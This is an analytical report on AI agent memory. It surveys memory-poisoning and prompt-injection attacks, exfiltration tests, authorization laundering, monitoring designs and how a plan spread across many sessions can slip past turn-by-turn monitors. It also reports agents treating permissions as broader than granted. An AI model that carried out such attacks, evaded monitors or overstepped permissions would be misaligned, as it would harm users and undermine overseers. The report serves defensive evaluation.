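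Memories need expiry dates partly because models often fail to detect when one is out of date. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites a test in which even the best models detected an invalidated memory only about 55% of the time. An outdated memory can also be worse than none. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), agents moved through a simulated space that contained lethal squares. The GPT-4o agent died in 74% of runs when it relied on an outdated memory and in 28% when it had no memory. Checking each entry before the agent used it removed most of this harm.

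An expiry date is therefore most useful for entries that software can't check. Looking up a phone number in the current directory each time is safer than guessing how long it will stay correct. A permission is harder to look up, so it should lapse unless someone renews it. Operators will probably have to build this themselves. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), existing systems can grant and check permissions, but almost none can revoke them or let them lapse. Expiry also has to reach every copy, since an agent may have copied the information into summaries, search indexes and caches, as *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out.

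Keeping only recent items is simple, and in tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues it kept the violation rate flat as history grew. But text that the agent keeps copying forward always counts as recent. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), such planted text was still in memory after more than 20 rounds. The harness should date a note from when its content first appeared, so that rewriting the note doesn't reset its age.

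Separate stores also limit how far a bad note can spread, which is why Mallen recommends them. What they prevent depends on how the operator divides them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a medical assistant that copies one diabetic patient's details into a reply to another. A separate store for each patient would prevent this, but one for each member of staff would not, because the same receptionist deals with both patients.

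### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Deleting, restricting and screening memory can look equally good in a test where none of the stored memories is harmful. This may explain why a study cited in *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) could not distinguish between retention policies on clean benchmarks. A test made up only of attacks is also misleading, because an agent that does nothing will pass it.

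*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks on an email assistant's memory succeeded and how well the assistant did seven kinds of harmless task. In each attack, the attacker sends an email meant to plant an instruction in the assistant's memory. After 100 ordinary sessions, the user mentions something private, such as their income, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends it to the attacker. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a searchable archive of past conversations as its memory.

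| Rule | Average success on harmless tasks | Harmonic mean | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full archive | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Store only what the user wrote | 89% | 70% | 5% |
| Store text only in pieces of 80 characters | 89% | 88% | 30% |
| Store nothing from a session that read the inbox | 71% | 0% | 5% |
| Block sending once a session has read the inbox, or memories that came from it | 71% | 0% | 0% |
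| No memory | 18% | 0% | 5% |

The harmonic mean is an average that falls to zero if the assistant fails completely at any one kind of task, a failure that the ordinary average hides. Blocking sending stopped every attack, but the assistant could no longer reply to an email it had read. That rule would suit an agent that only sorts mail. Storing only the user's words cut the assistant's success at recalling its own earlier work from 95% to 25%, and GPT-5-mini's from 100% to zero, although this rule looks like the best compromise. Piet and colleagues therefore advise weighting each kind of task by how often it comes up in the deployment.

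Each attack rate rests on about 20 test cases, so a difference of 5 points may be a single case. The ranking might also change for faults that no attacker causes. For example, storing only the user's words would do little about overbroad notes, because the user's own impatient remark causes them.

Zang and colleagues varied how much memory an agent uses at different stages. When the four memory systems returned seven items per question instead of one, correct answers rose from 25–29% to 53–64%, but so did successful attacks, from 5–12% to 36–54%. A search ranks items by relevance, and a harmful item can be as relevant as a helpful one.

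Storing less seemed to reduce successful attacks without making answers less accurate. Mem0 kept 37% of the information it received and LangMem kept 75%, yet both answered about 53% of questions correctly. Attacks succeeded against Mem0 in 33% of cases and against LangMem in 47%. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Turning on the systems' built-in tools for reconciling or updating stored memories reduced successful attacks by 11 to 25 percentage points and lowered correct answers by at most 4 points. An operator should therefore try storing less and cleaning up what is stored before reducing what the agent retrieves.

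### Keeping an accurate record of permissions

Permissions need stricter treatment than other memories because an error can authorize an action. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model maintain a memory of who may do what in an organisation, then gave a second model only that memory and a request. In one case, a manager let a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrowed this to lunches. A later accounting record listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model took this record as permission, and the second ordered $6,000 of refreshments.

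When the memory contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, it did so in one of 390 trials. The model was following the memory it had been given, so using a more careful model to carry out requests would help little.

Recording who wrote each note can reduce unauthorized actions, but using that record to screen permissions can also block legitimate ones. Cerruti and colleagues tested a strict version, which kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3% of the requests that the agent should have refused. But legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague. The filter also missed records that named the right manager but misstated the limits.

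Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages worked better. On average across three fields of work, it cut unauthorized actions from 27.7% to 4.3%, and legitimate actions rose slightly, but the first model had to read up to three times as much text. In one test, unauthorized actions were 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The best time to rebuild is just before an important action. Rebuilding requires the original messages, so an operator who deletes old records to limit memory may be unable to correct it.

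The agent's own statements should never count as a source of permission. When the researchers fed a log of the agent's decisions back into its history, the memory gained 171 permission records that cited only that log, compared with four when the log entries were neutral.

Keeping a permission's conditions in memory is necessary but not enough. The agents that Liang and colleagues tested treated permissions as broader than they were, even when they had the full transcript. Software should therefore check the conditions, which requires storing them in separate fields, such as the action, the recipients and the spending limit.

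Even an accurate record of a real approval can mislead an agent. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines cases in which an old approval stops the agent from asking again after circumstances have changed. Suppose a manager lets an agent send weekly figures to a mailing list, and someone later adds an outside consultant to the list. The permission still covers the list, but the manager might no longer agree. The record should therefore include the list's members as well as its name, and a change to either should cancel the permission.

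Human approval could catch such cases, but only if reviewers can spot the errors. Cerruti and colleagues tested this with a model as the reviewer. Given eight versions of a memory, it ended up with a fully correct one in 25% of cases, although at least one of the eight was fully correct in 54%. People may do better, but Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review is often a formality because reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how many planted errors they find and how often they overrule the system.

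Their paper is a perspective piece with no new experiment, but its recommendations for memory cover most of the options in the table. It recommends that each memory entry have a type, scope, source and time limit, and be revocable. It also recommends that agents not retrieve memories across users or tasks by default, and that old or untrusted memories not affect an important action until someone has verified them.

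### Screening what goes into memory

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, three common toolkits for building agents. None had any of the audit's six safeguards switched on by default, and none checked what went into memory.

They then built two safeguards and tested them on a simulated agent that decides welfare claims from income and household size. After ten claims, an attacker added a false note that the policy was to deny poorer applicants from one region. From then on, the agent denied every eligible applicant in that group.

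The first safeguard checks each note before the harness stores it. It rejects outside text that contains instructions to override policy or isn't in the required format, and any text that matches a pattern for denying claims to a particular group. This stopped every wrongful denial the note had caused in all three models tested. The second safeguard checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and folders, and it blocked all 100 attempted misuses. Both are ordinary software and take less than a millisecond.

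In a harder version of the test, with five eligibility conditions, the attack lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy only from 92.5% to 90% but raised wrongful denials in the targeted region from 25% to 87.5%. An operator who watches only overall accuracy would miss this harm, so error rates need to be broken down by client or region. With the check on notes, about 17% of the targeted decisions were still corrupted with GPT-4o-mini and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

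The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The check searches for wording like the attack's, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that rewording the attack could defeat it. The test also can't measure how much the check reduces the agent's usefulness, because the agent needed no memory to decide a claim. A model that reads each note for meaning is harder to fool with new wording, but the auditor that Das and colleagues tested still let many goals through. The limit on tools is the more reliable of the two safeguards because it works regardless of what the memory contains.

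### Predicting a violation before the agent answers

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that works at a later stage. Memory can cause a violation only if the agent retrieves something that doesn't belong in its answer, so software can look for the problem before the model writes anything. The monitor works as follows:

1. It extracts the names and attributes in the request and in each retrieved item.
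2. It compares them. A note about another patient with the same illness matches on the illness but not on the person.
3. It adds details of the search, such as each item's age and its similarity to the request.
4. It predicts whether the answer would be a violation.
5. If so, the harness removes the suspect items, has the agent answer without memory, or sends the request for verification.

Recall is the share of violations that the monitor flags. It was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the registrar's office, so the monitor missed only 2 to 3%. Precision is the share of flags that are right. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

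F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 scores were only 0.692 and 0.573, which implies a precision of about 54% and 40%, so roughly half of the alarms were false. These precision figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs.

The real figure is probably worse. A flag from the monitor counted as right if it agreed with the automated judge from the office experiments. But only 62% of that judge's flags were right in the medical practice, and 29% in the registrar's office. If the monitor's flags counted as right were genuine at the same rates, about 33% of all its flags in the medical practice and 12% in the registrar's office would point to a real violation.

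False alarms would also make up a larger share in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. Suppose that 20% of the test requests would have led to a violation, that 1% do in ordinary use, and that the monitor wrongly flags the same share of safe requests in both. Taking the judge's labels as correct, the results for 1,000 requests would be:

| | Violations | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
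| Medical practice, in the test | 200 | 194 | 167 |
| Registrar's office, in the test | 200 | 197 | 290 |
| Medical practice, in ordinary use | 10 | 10 | 206 |
| Registrar's office, in ordinary use | 10 | 10 | 359 |

At least 95% of the alarms in ordinary use would be false. If the harness sent every alarm to a person, that person would have to read between a fifth and two fifths of all requests and would probably start approving them unread. Having the agent answer those requests without memory would be less disruptive, but the agent couldn't use its history for them. Removing only the suspect items should be the least disruptive. Al-Tawaha and colleagues report how well the monitor predicts violations, but not how well agents work after any of these responses.

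Answering without memory also removes any warnings that the memory held, so protective rules should stay loaded. The operator then has to confirm that the rest of the memory is off. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) does this by sending one query with memory on and one with it off, and requiring that the system recall stored material only when memory is on. Testing only with memory off would prove little, because a memory store that was never connected would also pass.

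### A monitor without memory

The memoryless monitor on Mallen's list can't inherit a corrupted note, but it is weak at detecting a plan spread over many sessions. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that checking a system turn by turn can miss harm that builds up through individually innocent-looking steps.

Suppose an agent sends one page of a client list to the same outside address every day for a month. Each email looks like routine correspondence, so a monitor that checks one email at a time would find nothing suspicious. The agent's notes would give the monitor the missing history, but the agent may have written in them that the address belongs to a trusted partner.

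A better source of history is a log that the harness writes and the agent can't edit. Simple software can count how many attachments go to each address in a month and alert a person when the number is unusual. The log should contain only facts such as the time, the tool, the recipient and the file, because free text could carry a misleading note into the monitor. The memoryless monitor can then judge single actions while the counts cover longer periods. This makes plans spread over many actions easier to detect, but a plan could still stay below every threshold or use a route that nobody counts.

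### An office email agent

Suppose a firm of architects has an agent that reads the office inbox, drafts replies and arranges meetings. The operator might set these rules:

| Store | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Context and summaries of email threads | Clear them after each session; write a new summary from the original emails when needed | Updating an old summary carries its errors forward |
| Mailbox | Keep it, but never accept an email from outside as permission | The firm needs its mail, and anyone can write to the inbox |
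| Contact details | Look them up in the firm's directory each time | A stored address can go out of date |
| Client notes | One store per client, deleted 90 days after the project ends | One client's plans must not appear in another's email |
| Staff preferences, such as tone | Keep the 20 most recent, only from that person's own messages | Errors do little harm, and outsiders can't add any |
| Permissions | Record the person, action, recipients, limits and end date; a partner approves any that last over a week; software enforces them | A casual remark could otherwise become a standing rule |
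| The agent's notes on how to work | Delete them weekly; a person moves useful ones into the instruction file | They tend to record how to finish a task, not when to stop |
| Log of actions | The harness writes it, the agent can't read it, and the firm keeps it for a year | Monitors and investigators need this history, but the agent doesn't |

The operator still has to decide when the agent may send email. Blocking email whenever the agent has read the inbox would be safest, but the agent's main job is replying to email. A workable compromise is to let the agent reply to people already in a thread, without attachments, and hold all other email for staff review. An attacker already in the thread could still receive private information in a reply, so the agent should load only the notes on the client that thread concerns.

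On Monday, one of the architects tells the agent, "Just send the meeting confirmations, you don't need to ask me." The harness records a permission, valid until Friday, to send confirmations without attachments to people already invited. On Wednesday, a contractor writes from a new address and asks for the latest floor plans. The harness holds the agent's reply because no permission covers the attachment or the new address, even if the agent has noted that this architect dislikes being asked. The architect calls the contractor on the number in the directory before releasing the reply.

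Before relying on these rules, the operator should run the same set of harmless tasks and risky requests with full memory, with these rules and with no memory. If the agent drafts equally good replies without the client notes, the firm should delete them, because they add risk without improving the replies. If the drafts are much worse without the notes, the firm has a reason to keep them and spend staff time checking them.

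## What memory and long tasks are worth to customers and companies

The architects can find out what client notes are worth by running their agent with and without the notes. Demand across the whole market is harder to measure, partly because customers want memory for different reasons, some of which require a long record and others a few lines of text.

### A worker who can't form new memories

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd compares a stateless agent to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions, but almost every job has exceptions. Even in data entry, people learn which errors keep coming up, and a supervisor can prevent one with a remark like "watch that these two fields aren't reversed". The worker with amnesia would need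 that remark every morning, or a manual that gets a new line whenever something goes wrong. Herd writes that developers keep such manuals for their agents, and reportedly find it just as maddening.

The comparison is a little unfair to agents, which can read a long manual in seconds. Noticing an exception and writing it down is harder. If the agent does this, its notes may be too broad, as Liang and colleagues found. If a person does it, the operator has to pay for their time.

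Customers also don't want to pay for the same solution twice. If an agent without memory spends an hour finding out why a program crashes, the customer pays for that hour again the next time the problem comes up, and Herd adds that the agent might not find the answer again. Claw Times quotes a manager at Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, who credits memory with "97% fewer first-pass errors at 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency". The 97% also appears in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, but an Anthropic customer story gives it as a reduction in "initial critical errors", which may be a narrower category. This is one customer's testimonial on a seller's site, so it is weak evidence of what memory would save anyone else.

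Long projects need memory for a different reason. An agent, like a person, has to remember which parts of the job are finished and which depend on others. It can keep track of this in its context window until the job gets too long to fit. After that, it needs a summary, a progress log or some other record.

The most familiar complaint about AI without memory is that users have to repeat themselves. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new version of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash control underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic shopping list and leaves the diver to check what fits, whereas with memory it recommends a trigger that fits the diver's camera, housing and flash.

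Companionship is the hardest of these wants to satisfy with less memory. One reader of Herd's post said ChatGPT seemed more human as its memory filled up, and appeared to share the reader's values. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how companies' marketing came to reflect this appeal. In 2024 OpenAI promised to save people from repeating information, and by April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing of "ai systems that get to know you over your life". As Gaertner points out, marketing copy shows what companies think people want, though it doesn't prove that people want it. Lu and colleagues also saw models move far from their usual character in therapy-like conversations, so the users who would miss memory most may include some of those who most need a limit.

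The table pairs each thing customers and companies want with the limit that gets in the way of it. The last column gives untested suggestions for operators.

| What the customer wants | Limit that gets in the way | What might supply it with less memory |
|---|---|---|
| Not having to repeat preferences | No persistent memory | A short list that the user writes and can read |
| An agent that learns a job's exceptions | No persistent memory, or frequent resets of it | An instruction file to which a person adds each exception |
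| Work longer than one context window | Context resets; a cap on running time | A progress list that software builds from the project's own files |
| Not paying twice for a solution | No persistent memory | A script or procedure that someone has checked |
| Companionship | Any reset of persistent memory | Probably nothing, because the shared history is what the user values |

### What the measured gains consist of

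Sellers and journalists most often quote a 39% performance improvement for agent memory. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which announced the memory tool and context editing in September 2025. Anthropic measured it on an internal set of multi-step search tasks, using both features together. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the same baseline.

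So most of the gain came from clearing text away. If both percentages are relative to the same baseline, an agent that scored 50 with neither feature would have scored 64.5 with context editing alone and 69.5 with both. The memory tool would then have added 5 points, or about 8%, to the score with context editing alone. Anthropic gives no result for the memory tool alone. AI Engineer notes that the announcement also leaves out the baseline score, the exact scoring method and the number of tasks.

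Anthropic also does not say whether the agents kept their notes from one task to the next. If the agents used the notes only within a task, an operator could delete them after each task without losing any of the improvement. In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context. For this kind of work, limiting what stays in the context saves customers money.

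OpenAI's memory systems have become better at recalling facts about users, according to company figures reported by The Decoder. The 2024 system, which kept a list of saved facts, scored 41.5% on this task. The 2025 system added a background process that draws on past chats, and scored 67.9%. The 2026 system relies on an improved version of that process and scored 82.8%. The score for applying a user's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.

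These scores are evidence against the substitute in the first row of the table, a short list of facts. Such a list is easier to inspect than a profile that a program assembles from hundreds of chats, but it seems to miss much of what users expect an assistant to know. The test measures only whether ChatGPT remembers, not how much users would mind if it didn't. On the test's questions about keeping up with the passage of time, such as knowing that a trip has ended, ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%, so it still got about a quarter of them wrong.

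### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, which was two and a half months older. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long a person would need for them. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

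In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year.

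An agent may need two hours or two days to do a week of human work, so an operator can't work out a cap on session length from METR's figures. Agents do run for long stretches, though. Those in Anthropic's security incidents did, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) advertises an agent that can stay with a project "for hours if needed".

Low prices make long runs attractive. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers that had early access to the model, describes it as an engineer for hire at under $6 an hour. At that rate, the customer's largest expense may well be the employee who briefs the agent and restarts it. That employee spends less time on these tasks when the agent has memory and can work in longer sessions.

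It is less clear whether longer tasks depend on better memory. Herd suspected in 2025 that METR's tasks happened to need little memory. If so, the rapid growth in the length of tasks models can complete is weak evidence about jobs full of exceptions. Faisal reports that models still fall short of people when the work calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Both results fit Herd's picture of models as capable workers who never get to know the job, but neither shows that the models fall short because they lack memory.

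### Muse and Dots

In autumn 2026, two of the largest AI companies released always-on agents for people with no technical training. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) groups them with OpenClaw and Grok Bots as agents that retain context and keep working over time.

Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, keeps working after its owner closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval. It makes suggestions unprompted and can act on details that its owner mentioned only once. If someone plans a dinner party, Muse can suggest a menu, turn a recipe video they saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and consider their friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations.

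OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29. Each dot has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that a dot "can work towards your goals 24/7" and sometimes delivers finished work "before you even think to ask". When it has no assigned task, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help. One tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, adds that a dot keeps its context when it moves from ChatGPT into Slack or Teams, so a team can take over a project without a new briefing.

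| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | A virtual machine in the cloud | A cloud computer and, with permission, the owner's laptop |
| What it carries forward | Details from conversations, which the owner can tell it to forget | Preferences learned from feedback, and the context of projects |
| What it does unasked | Suggests ideas and acts on goals the owner has shared | Looks for useful work, with read-only access to apps |
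| Price | Free for most uses; $20 or $100 a month for more | Included in several paid ChatGPT plans |

Early reviewers liked what Dots did. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) recounts how Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had a dot turn down a radio interview that clashed with another appointment, draft an email to a lawyer and find the lease needed for an insurance form. Ortiz, who had rarely found a use for agents, set up a dot on a whim and was amazed by what it flagged without further input (*Dots opens up*, 2026).

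Some of this help needs less memory than the products keep. The forgotten invoice could be found from records in the owner's apps, so an agent that started afresh each morning and read those apps might have found it too. An agent could also look for work without running in one endless session, because a harness could start a new session every hour. The dinner party is different because, if the friends' allergies came up only once, in a chat last spring, the agent would need a stored memory to recall them.

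Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses and have them take notes in meetings. These additions will make Dots harder to empty, because text in an inbox can survive a reset of the agent's memory.

### What sellers gain

Memory benefits customers when it saves them time, but sellers can also gain from it in other ways, some of which don't help customers.

Meta plans to fund its Muse agent by taking a cut of the purchases the agent makes, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that Meta also sells subscriptions but expects most people to stay on the free tier. An agent that remembers its owner's tastes and acts without being asked should find more occasions to buy something. Meta says it keeps conversations with Muse out of its advertising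 systems, but it trains its models on people's interactions unless they opt out.

OpenAI sells Dots through subscriptions. Companies can try Dots at no extra cost until January 13, 2027, when OpenAI will turn the agents on by default. Ortiz thinks OpenAI hopes the companies will become hooked.

Memory is also an expense for the seller. Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI first limited Dots to its Pro plan partly because Dots uses so much computing power, and OpenAI says better efficiency allowed it to extend Dots to the cheaper Plus plan in December. OpenAI's new memory system reached free users only after the company had cut the computing needed to serve them about fivefold. Limits that exist because memory is expensive will go when the price falls, so operators can't rely on them as a safety measure.

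The way companies gain from memory that conflicts most with the customer's interest is that it makes leaving harder. If someone has used one assistant for two years and a rival becomes slightly better, switching means teaching the new assistant everything the old one has learned, so the customer may stay with the worse product. The more an assistant has learned about its user, the better a rival has to be to make switching worthwhile.

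Rivals have a reason to make switching easier. Gaertner describes a tool that Google introduced in March 2026 for moving memories into its Gemini assistant. The user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it has stored. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini and clicks a button. In Google's demonstration, the summary is a "User Onboarding Memory Log" that the old assistant put together from months of passing remarks.

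Importing a summary of an old assistant's memory into a new one works for facts and preferences. It probably works less well for an always-on agent, whose owner would also have to reconnect apps, grant permissions again and move unfinished work. The summary may also carry over the old assistant's mistakes, a risk Das and colleagues found when one model inherited another's memory. Users should therefore read the summary before importing it and leave out any standing permissions.

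There is little independent evidence that memory keeps customers or makes them pay more. Within weeks of Muse's launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. That figure doesn't show how many will stay, and because Muse is mostly free, it reveals little about what anyone would pay. One reader of Herd's post missed ChatGPT's memory after leaving for Claude and Mistral's assistant to support those companies, so memory had some value to that person but not enough to prevent the switch.

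A good test would give similar customers the same agent, some with memory and some without, at several prices, and count how many cancel. Without such a test, a company can't tell how many customers it would lose under a stricter limit. It might find that people pay for the finished work and care little about what the agent remembers afterwards.

### Customers who want less memory

Some people find that memory makes a product worse. When ChatGPT began drawing on all past chats in 2025, Willison objected that users could no longer read and delete individual notes, as they could under the earlier system. Memory also spoiled an experiment in which Willison asked a model to work out where a photograph was taken, because the model could get the answer from earlier conversations. Past chats could similarly influence the response when someone wants a fresh opinion on a draft or a business plan.

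In a comment on Herd's post, the writer gwern reported no clear big benefit from the same update and mentioned some drawbacks. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* keeps memory on because it removes the need to repeat information, but warns that OpenAI's summary page may not show everything ChatGPT has stored.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer a temporary mode that neither reads nor writes memory (Rijo 2026, *Agent memory*). The companies probably wouldn't maintain this mode if nobody wanted it. But it protects only people who see a reason to use it and remember to turn it on, and those most at risk from a bad stored memory may not know the mode exists.

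Business customers want control as well as persistence. When OpenAI announced its purchase of Ona, which lets agents run inside a customer's own cloud, it wrote that organisations need a say in where agents run, what they can access and how their activity is logged. A seller could offer these customers expiry dates and separate stores for agents' memory as features, and might lose few sales by doing so.

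Another reason programmers have had to limit an agent's context is that agents often worked better with less. This reason is weakening. Context resets helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed them, and Latent.Space reports that GPT-6 Astra stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. While resets improved the work, any protection they offered was an added benefit. If a model works just as well without them, the operator has to justify the lost time and context on safety grounds alone.

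## Keeping a limit in force when competitors drop theirs

A company that limits its agents' memory for safety still has to compete with companies that don't. Microsoft capped the length of chats with its Bing chatbot in 2023, and OpenAI launched an agent without memory in 2025, but both later loosened these limits. Each company may have fixed the problem that led to its limit by then, or it may only have given customers what they wanted.

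### Five turns in Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, with a limited group of users. On February 17 it capped their chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained on the Bing blog that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, users had to clear the context and start a new topic.

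Microsoft had reason to expect few complaints, because in its data the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But many users soon asked for longer chats. Five days after imposing the cap, the Bing team raised it to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and called this a first step. By the end of March, Microsoft allowed 20 turns per session.

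Figures like Microsoft's are based on sessions, so they can mislead about how many people will complain. If a random 2% of sessions run past a cap, someone who has 50 sessions a month has a 64% chance of hitting it at least once that month. To predict how unpopular a cap will be, a company should count the users who would ever reach it.

Demand explains the first increase, since the Bing team cited users' feedback and did not claim to have fixed the model. It was still working out how to bring back longer chats "responsibly". One more turn probably added little risk, because the trouble had come from a handful of long sessions. The move to 20 turns is harder to judge. Microsoft was also improving the model, so it may have fixed the fault as well as met the demand. It gave no failure rate for any session length in either of its February announcements, so outsiders had no baseline for judging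 the later caps.

### The agent without a memory

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. It could browse websites, run code and read connected apps such as email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists six defences against prompt injection, including disabling ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user.

OpenAI had reason to worry. In one set of tests, attackers tried to extract private information that was already in the agent's context, as loaded memories would be. The model resisted 78% of these attacks. It resisted only 67% when the attack required it to go and fetch the information. OpenAI's previous browsing agent had done slightly better, at 80% and 75%. (These figures are for the model alone, without the other five defences.)

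Even with memory disabled, the agent could still get private information from a user's email and files through connected apps, and cookies could keep the user logged in to websites between sessions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) advised people to disconnect apps they didn't need for a task.

OpenAI wrote of the memory limit, "We may revisit this in the future." It said something similar about its restrictions on the agent's network access and about a mode that paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user stopped watching. All three defences made the product less convenient. OpenAI made no such remark about safety training or automated monitors, which most users would never notice.

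OpenAI doesn't seem to have ever announced turning memory on in that product. The last entry in the release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), is from August 8, 2025, when OpenAI extended the agent to Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI later withdrew the agent, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now sends users to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026.

ChatGPT Work does use memory. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, reconstructed its design from the outside three weeks after the launch. Each task starts with short summaries of recent tasks and a user profile that ChatGPT's memory system compiles. The agent can search older conversations through a separate tool, but it can't edit the profile or write notes that other tasks load by default.

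Because the agent can't edit the profile, an injected instruction can't easily plant a false memory in it. But the fault OpenAI named in 2025, and its reason for disabling memory, was that attackers could take information out. An attacker might still trick an agent that can read the profile into sending it somewhere. To prevent this, OpenAI relies partly on auto-review, in which a model checks important actions before they happen. Auto-review may well work better than the 2025 defences, but OpenAI's launch post gave no figure to compare with the earlier 78%. The post therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault or had decided that memory was worth the risk.

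Customers wanted both memory and longer runs. OpenAI now calls memory "a critical part of the ChatGPT experience". Tasks in an earlier OpenAI browser agent tended to stop after a few minutes, while ChatGPT Work can continue for hours, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

In August 2026, code for an unreleased "Persistent Mode" turned up in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, along with a feature that would let the agent create its own follow-up tasks. Gizmodo thought OpenAI needed the mode because rivals were ahead on always-on agents and users complained that Codex stopped before it had finished. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had described pausing a long-running model after unwanted behaviour.

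Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI said in advance under what condition it would lift its limit, so each could decide later, when the pressure was greatest. A company could publish that condition along with the limit. Microsoft could have promised to allow 20 turns once the model was no more confused at the twentieth turn than at the fifth. OpenAI could have promised to restore memory once the whole product, with memory on, resisted 99% of a fixed set of attacks. Customers would then know what had to happen before the limit was lifted, and a product manager who wanted to lift it sooner would have to argue against the published condition.

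### What replaced the limits

The safeguards on Dots, OpenAI's always-on agent, restrict its actions but not its memory. According to Riley, a dot has read-only access to its owner's apps while it looks for work without being asked, auto-review checks any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information, and a monitor can pause or stop the agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) adds that purchases need the owner's approval and that owners must change passwords themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that owners can also write their own rules for what a dot may do.

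| Fault | What a memory or time limit does about it | What Dots has instead | What could get past that |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction makes the agent leak private details | Leaves nothing in memory to leak | Auto-review before the agent shares information | A message that looks like ordinary work |
| The agent does harm while working unasked | Allows no sessions that a user didn't start | Read-only access to apps | Text that the agent reads now and acts on in a later task |
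| Small steps add up over a long run | Ends the session early | A monitor that can pause or stop the agent | One quick action, or steps spread over several tasks |
| The agent buys something its owner doesn't want | Very little | The owner's approval | An owner who approves without reading |

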